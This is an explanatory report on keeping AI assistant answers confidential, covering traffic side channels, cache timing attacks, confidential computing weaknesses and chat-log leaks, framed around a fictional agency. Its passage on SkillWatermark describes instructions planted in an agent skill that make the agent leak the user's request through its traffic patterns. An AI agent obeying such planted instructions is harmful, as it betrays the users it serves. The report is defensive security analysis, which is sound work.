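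The classifiers scored more than 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, on a measure that combines how many target conversations a classifier finds with how often its alarms are right. A perfect score is 100 per cent. They scored 82 to 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 per cent for Amazon's Nova models, so those services leaked less information, but still leaked some.

Nearly half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering. On a real network the share would be tiny, so most alarms could be false, as with filters that scan answers for rare leaks. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

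In the fictional agency, this means about ten of the day's 100,000 answers would be targets, and the eavesdropper would find two of them. This projection is uncertain, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. For several models, the share of alarms that are correct drops to exactly 10.5 per cent when the eavesdropper tries to find half the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce that figure, so each test probably contained about that many unrelated questions. A test of that size could easily show no false alarms even if the true rate were one in 2,000. At that rate, the agency's traffic would produce 50 false alarms a day alongside the two correct ones.

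An eavesdropper who can follow individuals does better. Suppose an employee asks ten questions about a secret investigation in a month, and the eavesdropper flags anyone who triggers three alarms. If errors are independent, the eavesdropper has about a one in three chance of catching that employee and would wrongly flag only about five of the 10,000 others, which is few enough to investigate. The agency should therefore worry more about someone watching its office network, where each laptop has its own connection, than about someone watching the mixed traffic further along.

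*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that an eavesdropper doing this kind of analysis needs a place on the network path and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that the result is only ever a probability.

### Leaks from speculative decoding and response time

Speculative decoding speeds up a model's answers by quickly guessing several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. The timing of the messages therefore depends on the text: a predictable phrase such as "as soon as possible" may come out in one burst, while an unusual surname may need several passes.

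*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) found that padding every token to the same length doesn't solve this, because the size of a message still shows how many tokens the model accepted in that pass. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used timing instead. McDonald and Bar Or report that this let an eavesdropper tell some prompts apart, and that an attacker who also interacted with the system could sometimes recover sensitive information. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises another study, in which classifiers identified about 70 per cent of conversation topics from these bursts.

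An operator can turn speculative decoding off, but answers will be slower. Alternatively, the operator can send messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals, however many tokens are ready.

Sending the whole answer at once hides the bursts but not the total time. A model takes longer to write more tokens, and *Time Will Tell* (2024) used this to infer facts about a request, such as the target language of a translation. If the agency's assistant wrote one line when it rejected a complaint and a page when it upheld one, the wait alone would reveal the decision. This leak is harder to remove than the one from speculative decoding, because every model that writes token by token has it. Caches shared by several customers cause a separate timing leak inside the provider's computers.

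### Newer attacks

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover whole conversations despite the defences then in use. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim, asks the application many questions and stores each conversation with its traffic pattern. After capturing the victim's traffic, the attacker finds the most similar stored patterns and has language models write a conversation that fits, then refine it over several rounds. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. This is worrying for an agency because a curious colleague already has an account on the same application and may be on the same wireless network. Specialised applications are also easier targets because their users ask more similar questions than users of a general assistant do.

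The best recent measurements come from Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and used only the size, timing and direction of messages. Their classifier identified the model 97.7 per cent of the time. It sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, and was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. For teams of AI agents, it identified the type of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy.

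These tests favoured the attacker. The researchers ran fairly small open models on their own server, and the classifier chose from a complete list of possible answers. On the open internet, it would have to handle other models and kinds of prompt. Knowing that someone asked for a summary also reveals much less than knowing what the summary says.

*SkillWatermark* describes a more active attack on AI agents. The attacker adds instructions to a skill, which is a package of directions that extends what an agent can do. The added instructions make the agent's traffic form patterns that carry information about the user's request, so the eavesdropper no longer needs a classifier trained on similar prompts. An operator that lets staff install skills should review each skill as it would any other software, because encryption won't stop a signal that the agent produces.

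### Padding, batching and sending the whole answer

Padding adds meaningless data to a message to hide its size. In the example about late suppliers, the six messages total 635 bytes. Padding each one to 128 bytes brings the total to 768, an increase of 133 bytes or 21 per cent. All six messages are then the same size, but the eavesdropper can still count them and time the gaps. If an average answer had 300 tokens and needed the same padding per token, padding the agency's 100,000 daily answers would add about 0.7 gigabytes of traffic a day, a small amount for an organisation of 10,000 people.

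Batching sends several tokens together. Groups of three would turn the example into two messages of 122 and 113 bytes, 235 in total. This is less than the original because the assistant sends the fixed overhead twice instead of six times. Sending the whole answer at once would take 135 bytes. Padding that message to 256 bytes would hide the answer's exact length and still use less than half the original traffic.

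Sending tokens in batches delays the text the user sees. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds to generate. With batches of five, new words appear every tenth of a second, a delay most people would barely notice. If the assistant sends the whole answer at once, the user looks at an empty screen for six seconds.

| Method | What remains visible | Delay | Traffic | Known users, November 2025 |
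|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Rough sizes, number of messages, timing | Very little | Some increase | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Padding to a fixed size | Number of messages, timing | Very little | 21% more in the example | Not reported |
| Batching | Size and timing of each group | A fraction of a second | Usually less | Google, Anthropic, Alibaba |
| Dummy messages | Partly disguised sizes and timing | Very little | Two to three times as much | Not reported |
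| Whole answer | Total length and waiting time | The full generation time | Less | A choice for application developers |

McDonald and Bar Or found that Microsoft's random padding lowered the attack's score on GPT-4o mini from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. They considered this probably enough to end the practical risk from current techniques, though with a score that high, a better attack may still be possible. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models, but lowered the score on GPT-4o mini only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, for reasons they could not explain. The attack still scored about 99 per cent on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba had probably chosen batching for performance rather than secrecy.

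After the researchers warned the companies in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI added random padding to streamed responses, but Zhang and colleagues found padding in its web chat and not in its API. The two teams may have tested at different times. A contractor that uses the API should record some of its own traffic to check whether responses are padded.

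Stronger protection exists, but it adds traffic. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reviews defences designed to hide which websites people visit. Sending data at a constant rate can in theory remove the differences between sites, but it more than doubles the traffic. Other methods add less, but when researchers tested nine of them against modern classifiers, most gave less protection than their inventors had claimed. One newer method stopped 97 per cent of attacks while adding less than 2 per cent to traffic, but it was also designed for website visits and would need testing on AI answers.

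For most of the agency's work, sending tokens in batches of at least five, with each batch padded to a fixed size, would be a sensible compromise. For disciplinary or medical questions, the assistant should wait a standard time and then send the whole answer, padded. Zhang and colleagues note that most application developers can't add padding because it means changing the streaming format. A contractor that writes both the server software and the page employees see can make that change for the office network, where the risk is greatest.

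### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

These defences don't help if an eavesdropper can decrypt the answer, and the weak point is the handshake. Each machine sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with a private number, so that both arrive at the same secret. With ordinary computers and published methods, an eavesdropper who records the public values can't work out the secret in any practical time, but they could with a large enough quantum computer. If they had also recorded the encrypted answers, they could then read them all, even if the agency and its suppliers had deleted their own copies years before. The US National Security Agency warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later with a quantum computer (NSA (2026)).

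Post-quantum key exchange replaces the vulnerable calculation with one that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST's standard, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many systems use X25519MLKEM768, a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with X25519, an older method based on elliptic curves, so an attacker has to break both to get the key. The hybrid adds about two kilobytes to the handshake and nothing to each answer. It doesn't hide the size or timing of messages, so an operator also needs padding.

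On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an AI model, on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, the new attack would not come close to breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM.

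For a lattice built from a fixed number of blocks of size n, the work needed for the attack grows roughly as n to the power of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gets its extra security by adding blocks, so the result doesn't directly give a practical attack on it. CIRG expects improvements and recommends using hybrids, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that algorithms are easy to replace. It also advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, since a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less effort. On 3 December, NIST (2026) similarly said that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

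The older methods may also have a more immediate problem. On 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not say which methods were affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. This is one expert's reading, not an official finding. If it is right, someone could decrypt recorded traffic without waiting for a quantum computer, and the hybrid would depend almost entirely on ML-KEM.

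An agency doesn't need to settle that question before acting, because the hybrid is already widely available. But it needs to check each connection separately, since the contractor may use the hybrid with employees' browsers but not with the model company. A promise of "TLS 1.2 or higher" is not enough, because the hybrid works only with TLS 1.3. Changing the key exchange also doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. The agency should start with the connections whose answers will remain sensitive longest. A summary of an employee's medical file could still do harm in ten years, when few people will care about a list of late suppliers.

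## Keeping answers private on shared computers

When the agency's question reaches the model company, a server decrypts it and processes it alongside questions from other customers. Sharing a server saves a lot of money because a graphics processor (GPU) must read the model's weights from memory to write each token, and one read can advance dozens of answers at once. Customers' data should stay separate, but it can mix in the web software that fetches each user's records, in the key-value caches and in the GPU's memory.

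### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history. OpenAI traced the fault to ordinary web software rather than the model.

The company kept users' details in a fast temporary store called Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers reached Redis through a pool of connections, which they reused for different users' requests. If a request was cancelled after it was sent but before the reply arrived, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user of that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data and caused an error, but occasionally the type matched and the software showed one user's data to another.

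A server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday caused a surge in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment details, such as a billing address and the last four digits of a card, for 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active at the time. OpenAI believed that extremely few of them had their data seen by anyone. It gave no figure for the chat titles.

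OpenAI and the library's maintainers fixed the bug, and OpenAI added a check that data returned from the store belongs to the user who requested it. The check is more valuable than the fix because it also works against bugs that nobody has found yet. The fictional agency's contractor should have the same check on every store that holds answers, and test it by cancelling many requests under heavy load.

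### How response times reveal a shared cache

A model answers sooner when a prompt begins with text that is already in its key-value cache. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. It detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model.

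Their test used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker", and prompts of 5,000 random letters that nobody else would have sent. In one procedure, the victim sent a prompt up to 25 times, and then the attacker sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. In the other, the attacker sent a new prompt. The researchers measured the time until the attacker received the first token, collecting 250 timings from each procedure in random order. Without a shared cache, the two sets of timings should differ only by chance.

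To compare them, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible time t, it takes the share of replies that arrived within t in each set, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over t of [share of repeated prompts answered within t − share of new prompts answered within t]

Suppose 70 per cent of the repeated prompts got a reply within half a second, but only 20 per cent of the new ones did. The gap, D, is then at least 0.5. With 250 timings in each set, the probability of a gap of D or more by chance is roughly e^(−250D²). For a gap of 0.5, that is less than one in 10²⁷. Gu and colleagues required a probability below one in 100 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27. They set a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one provider.

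For the chat models in the audit, even the version of the test with 25 victim requests cost between $1.69 and $8.44, so a buyer with two accounts of its own could afford to repeat it after each major update.

The practical danger is that an attacker could confirm a guess about a long text. A supplier holding a leaked tender document, for example, might find out whether another customer had just submitted the same document. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more but was no better than chance for very short ones. The researchers could not recover prompts word by word, because one wrong token breaks the match and they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second measurement may detect only the attacker's own guess.

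Gu and colleagues warned the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing a cache between customers for the affected model, which converts text into numbers for search. The audit found the same problem in Microsoft's equivalent model, and Microsoft now states in its documentation that prompt caches are not shared between Azure subscriptions. Anthropic's chat model and OpenAI's already kept a separate cache for each organisation, as documented.

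### Data left behind in graphics memory

A GPU also has a small, fast area called local memory, where it keeps the numbers for its current calculation. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that some chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm didn't clear this area before the next program ran. A program of fewer than ten lines could read whatever the previous user had left there.

On one AMD graphics card, the flaw leaked about 181 megabytes for each question put to a small language model. The attacker first used the leaked data to identify the victim's model, which had to be one with publicly available weights. The attacker then captured the numbers going into the model's final layer and repeated the last calculation with those weights, which reproduced the victim's answer with high accuracy.

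The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model could not carry out the attack. NVIDIA, whose chips appeared to dominate the AI market, confirmed that its devices were not affected. The flaw matters more to an office that runs an open model on shared workstations, or to phone users who have installed a malicious app.

By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newer A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the M2 still appeared vulnerable. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, Imagination had fixed its few affected chips, and AMD was still considering what to do. Programmers can protect themselves by overwriting local memory with zeros at the end of each GPU program, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, may remove that step as unnecessary, and it is difficult to check whether it has. An operator with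 older hardware would do better to stop sharing it between tenants.

### Separate caches or a separate machine

An operator can give each organisation or each user a separate cache, or rent hardware that no other customer uses.

| Arrangement | Who might still learn something | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cache for all customers | Any customer | Fastest | Lowest |
| A cache for each organisation | Colleagues | Nearly as fast | Slightly higher |
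| A cache for each user | Nobody, through the cache | Slower first token after a pause | More repeated computing |
| Dedicated hardware | Colleagues, unless they have separate caches | No competition from other customers | Highest, because idle time costs money |

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep much of the speed benefit, since different people rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. That is less true of an office assistant, whose prompts all begin with the same system prompt. A cache may expire after only five or ten minutes without use. One shared by the whole agency would not expire during an eight-hour workday, because the assistant gets more than three questions a second. But each employee asks only ten questions a day, so with separate caches the model might have to process the system prompt again for almost every question.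 If the system prompt is 2,000 tokens long, that could mean processing up to 200 million extra tokens a day.

Per-user caches may also fail to separate the agency's staff. If the contractor sends every question through one account, the model company treats all 10,000 employees as one user. The contractor could open an account for each sensitive group, such as the disciplinary team. It could also separate groups by starting each group's prompts with a different secret string, because the cache works only when prompts match from the first token.

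Dedicated hardware protects answers from other customers even if the provider makes a mistake with its caches or its GPUs leave data behind, but it costs much more per answer. At six seconds an answer, the agency would have about 21 answers in progress at any moment of an eight-hour day, which one well-chosen server might handle. But if staff work 40 hours a week, the agency would use the server for only 24 per cent of the time it paid for. A separate cache for each group is enough for most work. Dedicated hardware makes sense for an agency that is busy around the clock or whose rules forbid sharing.

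None of these arrangements stops the provider's own administrators from reading the machine's memory.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Cloud companies divide a physical server into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. The software that divides the server, called the hypervisor, can normally read everything inside the virtual machines. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

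Keeping answers private on a shared computer begins with the processor encrypting a virtual machine's memory, using a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the GPU by encrypting the links between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

The next step is attestation, in which the processor takes a fingerprint of the software that the protected machine loaded at launch and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The GPU produces a similar report. The employee's device, or a service it trusts, compares these reports with the fingerprints of approved software.

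The protected machine gets the key for the conversation only if they match. The device encrypts the question so that only the protected machine can read it, and the servers in between pass on scrambled data. The machine decrypts the question, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before it leaves. The provider's staff can still switch the machine off, but they should not be able to read the question or the answer.

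### Google's and Apple's designs

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a working system for AI features on devices such as its Pixel phones. A phone connects through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address. It proves that it may use the service with an anonymous token, so the user's identity doesn't travel with the question. The question first reaches a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, which passes it to other machines over encrypted connections. The machines check each other's software before they connect. The model runs on Google's own AI chips, in a setup that Google describes as comparable to ordinary confidential computing.

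Google says administrators cannot open a command line on these machines, even in an emergency, and that the system discards user data when the session ends. By default, nothing may leave through logs or monitoring tools. This removes a common source of accidental leaks but makes faults harder to diagnose.

Outsiders could check only part of the system at launch. Google published fingerprints of its server programs and had an outside auditor review the design. But an internal Google service checked the attestations and released the keys, so users had to trust Google to run that service honestly. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later versions.

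Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar system that now also runs in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, which nobody can alter unnoticed. Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for parts that could leak user data if compromised. It also says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to protect against people with privileged access.

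### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much the protection reduces performance on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They ran each workload with the protection on and then off, changing nothing else.

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
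| Large model on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer when encrypted, and in one test the processor sent about 181 of them for every step of an answer. Encryption raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the researchers bundled all the commands into one, encryption raised it only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

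Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures, but their method is careful and they report the bad results along with the good. They did not measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes. The lowest figures may not apply to the agency, because they come from workloads with long answers. Overhead is higher for long prompts with short answers, and an assistant that adds ten retrieved passages to each question is likely to have that pattern. A trial on the agency's own questions would show how much overhead to expect.

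### Attacks on protected memory

Several recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled result. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone who records memory traffic can build a dictionary of scrambled values and eventually extract the key that signs attestations. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI work on NVIDIA GPUs without protection while making it appear protected. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security study, helps explain why by describing how NVIDIA's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine on the processor.

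*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different attack. Encryption hides the contents of memory but doesn't show whether they are up to date. The researchers built a device from $159 of parts that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor goes on using old data that the attacker prepared. On Intel's system, they used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory in plain text. They then restored the original settings, so the victim noticed nothing. They could also make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. AMD's system is also vulnerable to dropped writes.

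The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the device. These requirements rule out most outsiders, but not a technician at the data centre, someone who tampers with hardware during delivery, or a government that can order access.

The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), said that the company planned no fix because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is designed to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. This is consistent with both companies' technical documents, but it is hard to reconcile with the common sales claim that customers need not trust the cloud provider, since the provider controls the building and therefore has physical access to the machines.

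Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's system in which a malicious hypervisor redirects the security processor's memory traffic while the machine sets up its protections. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD processors. The chip derives its attestation key from that secret, so buyers should ask which processor generation they are getting as well as whether its software is current.

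Another weakness of attestation is that it proves what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a device check a genuine server and then divert its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other products. A record of approved machines, like Apple's, might make diversion harder, as long as the device checks it against the machine that receives the data.

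### Failures in ordinary software

So far, the publicly known breaches of protected AI services have had ordinary causes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two cases from November. Phala, a company that sells only protected AI services, had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An attacker got in through its monitoring dashboard. OpenRouter, a marketplace that had sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, stopped sending it any.

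At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker still got inside the protected machine. The software that ran the model had an administrative function that could execute code, and the company had never set a password for it. A second bug let outside requests reach that function. Volunteer auditors had reported the missing password in August but missed the rest of the attack path.

A third flaw affected answers directly. Venice, which resells protected services, offered what it called end-to-end encryption. The key that determined who could read the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it every time. An insider at Venice could have substituted another key and read the answers, even if the question was safe and the attestation was genuine. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

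An attestation shows that the approved program is running, but that program may still have security flaws. A buyer should therefore ask for an independent review of the whole path, from the employee's device to the model and back.

### Whether it could meet an "eyes off" rule

GSA's draft "eyes off" rule let people see government data when strictly necessary, but Google's design blocks access even in emergencies. With Google's design, the agency would have to accept that engineers may take longer to fix a fault when they can't see the answer that caused it.

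Providers also want to look for misuse, which has usually required keeping conversations where staff can read them. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations and reports only the kind of activity it found. The customer either stores the conversations or holds the encryption keys, so OpenAI's staff cannot open them even after an alert. Some software still has to decrypt the text to check it, so the agency should ask where that software runs and who can change it.

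The barrier also has to cover the contractor's server, which handles every answer as plain text. If only the model company uses protected hardware, the contractor's administrators can read all 100,000 answers a day. Moving the contractor's application and its search index into protected machines would solve this, though their logs would need separate protection.

Even then, the hypervisor may be able to see which parts of memory a protected machine uses. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to research that traced this memory use on Intel's system. It classes the techniques as known and outside the scope of AMD's own protection. The size and timing of network messages can also leak information.

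Well-configured confidential computing is a strong barrier against a curious administrator working remotely, and it could meet an "eyes off" rule for data in use. It is weaker against a determined employee with physical access to the server. An agency that relies on it should also require supervised access to the server racks, with two people present whenever anyone opens a machine, because installing an interposer takes only minutes.

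## Storing, sharing and deleting answers

Confidential computing protects an answer only while a machine is processing it, but saved copies last much longer. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies exposed more than half a million saved chats through ordinary mistakes, such as open storage and badly designed sharing buttons.

### What to keep

For each stored copy, the fictional agency has to decide whether anyone needs it, how long to keep it, whose key encrypts it and who may open it. These choices would suit most of its everyday work:

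| Copy | Keep it? | How long | Whose key | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Yes, because staff return to old answers | 90 days | The agency's | The employee who asked |
| Model company's safety logs | Only if the company refuses zero retention | 30 days | The model company's | A few named reviewers |
| Contractor's access records | Yes, without the text of answers | One year | The contractor's | Security staff |
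| Analytics | Totals only | One year | The contractor's | The product team |
| Backups | Yes | 35 days | The agency's | Nobody, except to restore data |
| Exports | Only for a specific task | Until the task ends | The agency's | The people doing the task |
| Shared links | Yes, inside the agency | Seven days | The agency's | Named colleagues |

If an official relies on an answer to make a decision, the agency may have to keep that answer for years as an official record. The agency should copy the answer into its records system so that it can still delete the rest of the chat on time.

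If the agency holds its own key, it can cut off the contractor's access to every stored chat at once, for instance during a dispute. But the agency loses its chat history if it loses the key, so it needs a well-guarded spare.

Analytics are easy to overlook because the data often goes straight from the employee's browser to another company. Many websites include small programs from outside firms that count clicks or record what visitors do. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited 42 chatbot platforms, including specialist ones for health, law and education. It found that 21 leaked conversation titles to outside trackers and nine leaked users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which let a tracker link a conversation to a person.

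A title such as "Appeal against a five-day suspension" reveals a lot even without the rest of the chat. The contractor should remove outside programs from every page that displays answers. It can also give the browser a list of the only sites those pages may contact, which would block a tracker added later by mistake.

### Open databases and open storage

In January 2025, the security company Wiz examined the public web addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with chat history and secret access keys in plain text. A visitor could run commands on the database from a browser. DeepSeek promptly closed the database to the public after Wiz reported it.

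Either a password or a firewall rule that let only DeepSeek's own servers connect would have prevented this. The contractor should use both, because the firewall still works if somebody forgets to set the password. Keeping chats and access keys out of the logs would have limited the damage even with the database open.

A similar mistake exposed 17.6 million files at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to AI models through one account. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found the files in an open storage bucket, a kind of online folder. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) says they included business documents and more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor copied anything.

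Cloud companies offer a setting that blocks public access to all of a customer's storage, and it would have prevented the 302.ai leak. The case also shows that an agency has to ask about every company between its staff and the model, because a reseller can expose an answer that the model company never stored.

### Links that search engines could find

Search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats by August 2025, according to *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). Some contained medical questions or business details, and at least one contained a password. When a user pressed "share", perhaps to email a chat to a friend, Grok published the link on its website, where search engines could index it, without warning the user that the chat could become public.

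ChatGPT users had to choose to make a chat discoverable, and a note warned them that it could appear in search results. Google still indexed more than 4,500 shared chats, some of them highly personal. OpenAI then removed the option. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that the option gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

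The figure of 4,500 is probably too low. Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online* cites two researchers who found more than 100,000 shared ChatGPT chats in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. Those copies remained after Google removed the chats from its search results.

Requiring a sign-in would have prevented both leaks, because a search engine's software cannot log in as an employee. The agency should also make links expire and let the owner withdraw them. Asking search engines to ignore a page gives weaker protection, since anyone with the link can still read it and an archive may save it.

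### Guessing another conversation's number

A chat behind a login page can still leak if the software doesn't check who owns it. Suppose the address of an employee's conversation with the agency's assistant ends in 48213. The employee changes the number to 48214 and sees a colleague's chat, because the server checked only that the employee had signed in. Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference.

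One curious employee could copy a full day's conversations this way in about 42 minutes, using a simple program that requests ten conversations a second. This assumes that an average conversation has four answers, so the agency's staff create 25,000 conversations a day.

The server should check on every request that the user may read that particular conversation. Long random conversation identifiers would make guessing impractical and are a useful addition to this check, but they should not replace it because they can still leak through browser histories, logs and forwarded emails.

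### Keeping records without keeping the text

Security staff want to keep records for a long time because they may not discover an intrusion until months later, but privacy law favours deleting them sooner. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose for using the data requires. Much of this conflict is over the text of the answers, which investigators need less often than records of who opened which answers.

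The contractor can therefore keep two sets of records. One contains the text and expires quickly. The other lists the user, the time, the conversation's identifier and the files the assistant used, and lasts a year. At 500 bytes per answer, a year of these records would take up only about 18 gigabytes. They still contain personal data, so the agency needs a reason to keep them for a year.

The contractor can also store a fingerprint of each answer, a short code that its software computes from the text with a secret key. If an answer later appears in a newspaper, an investigator can compute its fingerprint and look for it in the records. A match shows which employee received the answer. This works only for exact copies, because changing one word changes the code.

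### The court orders on ChatGPT logs

A court can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. Other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to stop deleting chats that might contain their articles.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a blanket order in January 2025, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say in its later responses whether it would. On 13 May, Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to preserve and segregate, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. This applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

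OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June. It argued that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were more than enough for a representative sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 per cent of the extra data was irrelevant to their claims, and that full compliance would require major changes to its systems. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete those chats to hide what they had done, but OpenAI said the publishers had no evidence for this.

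OpenAI's best argument concerned the API, whose customers could not choose individual logs to delete from the standard 30-day store and so could not have hidden evidence that way. The order still covered the API, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright.

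The order's duty to keep new material lasted until 26 September. If the fictional agency's contractor had used OpenAI's API with ordinary retention, OpenAI would by then have held about 16.6 million of the agency's answers, including those from the 30 days before 13 May, instead of the usual three million.

The parties then agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

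In a separate dispute over which logs the publishers could examine, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that this was disproportionate to the needs of the case and that the court had played down users' privacy. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations itself, but Judge Wang rejected the offer and Judge Stein upheld the ruling in early January 2026.

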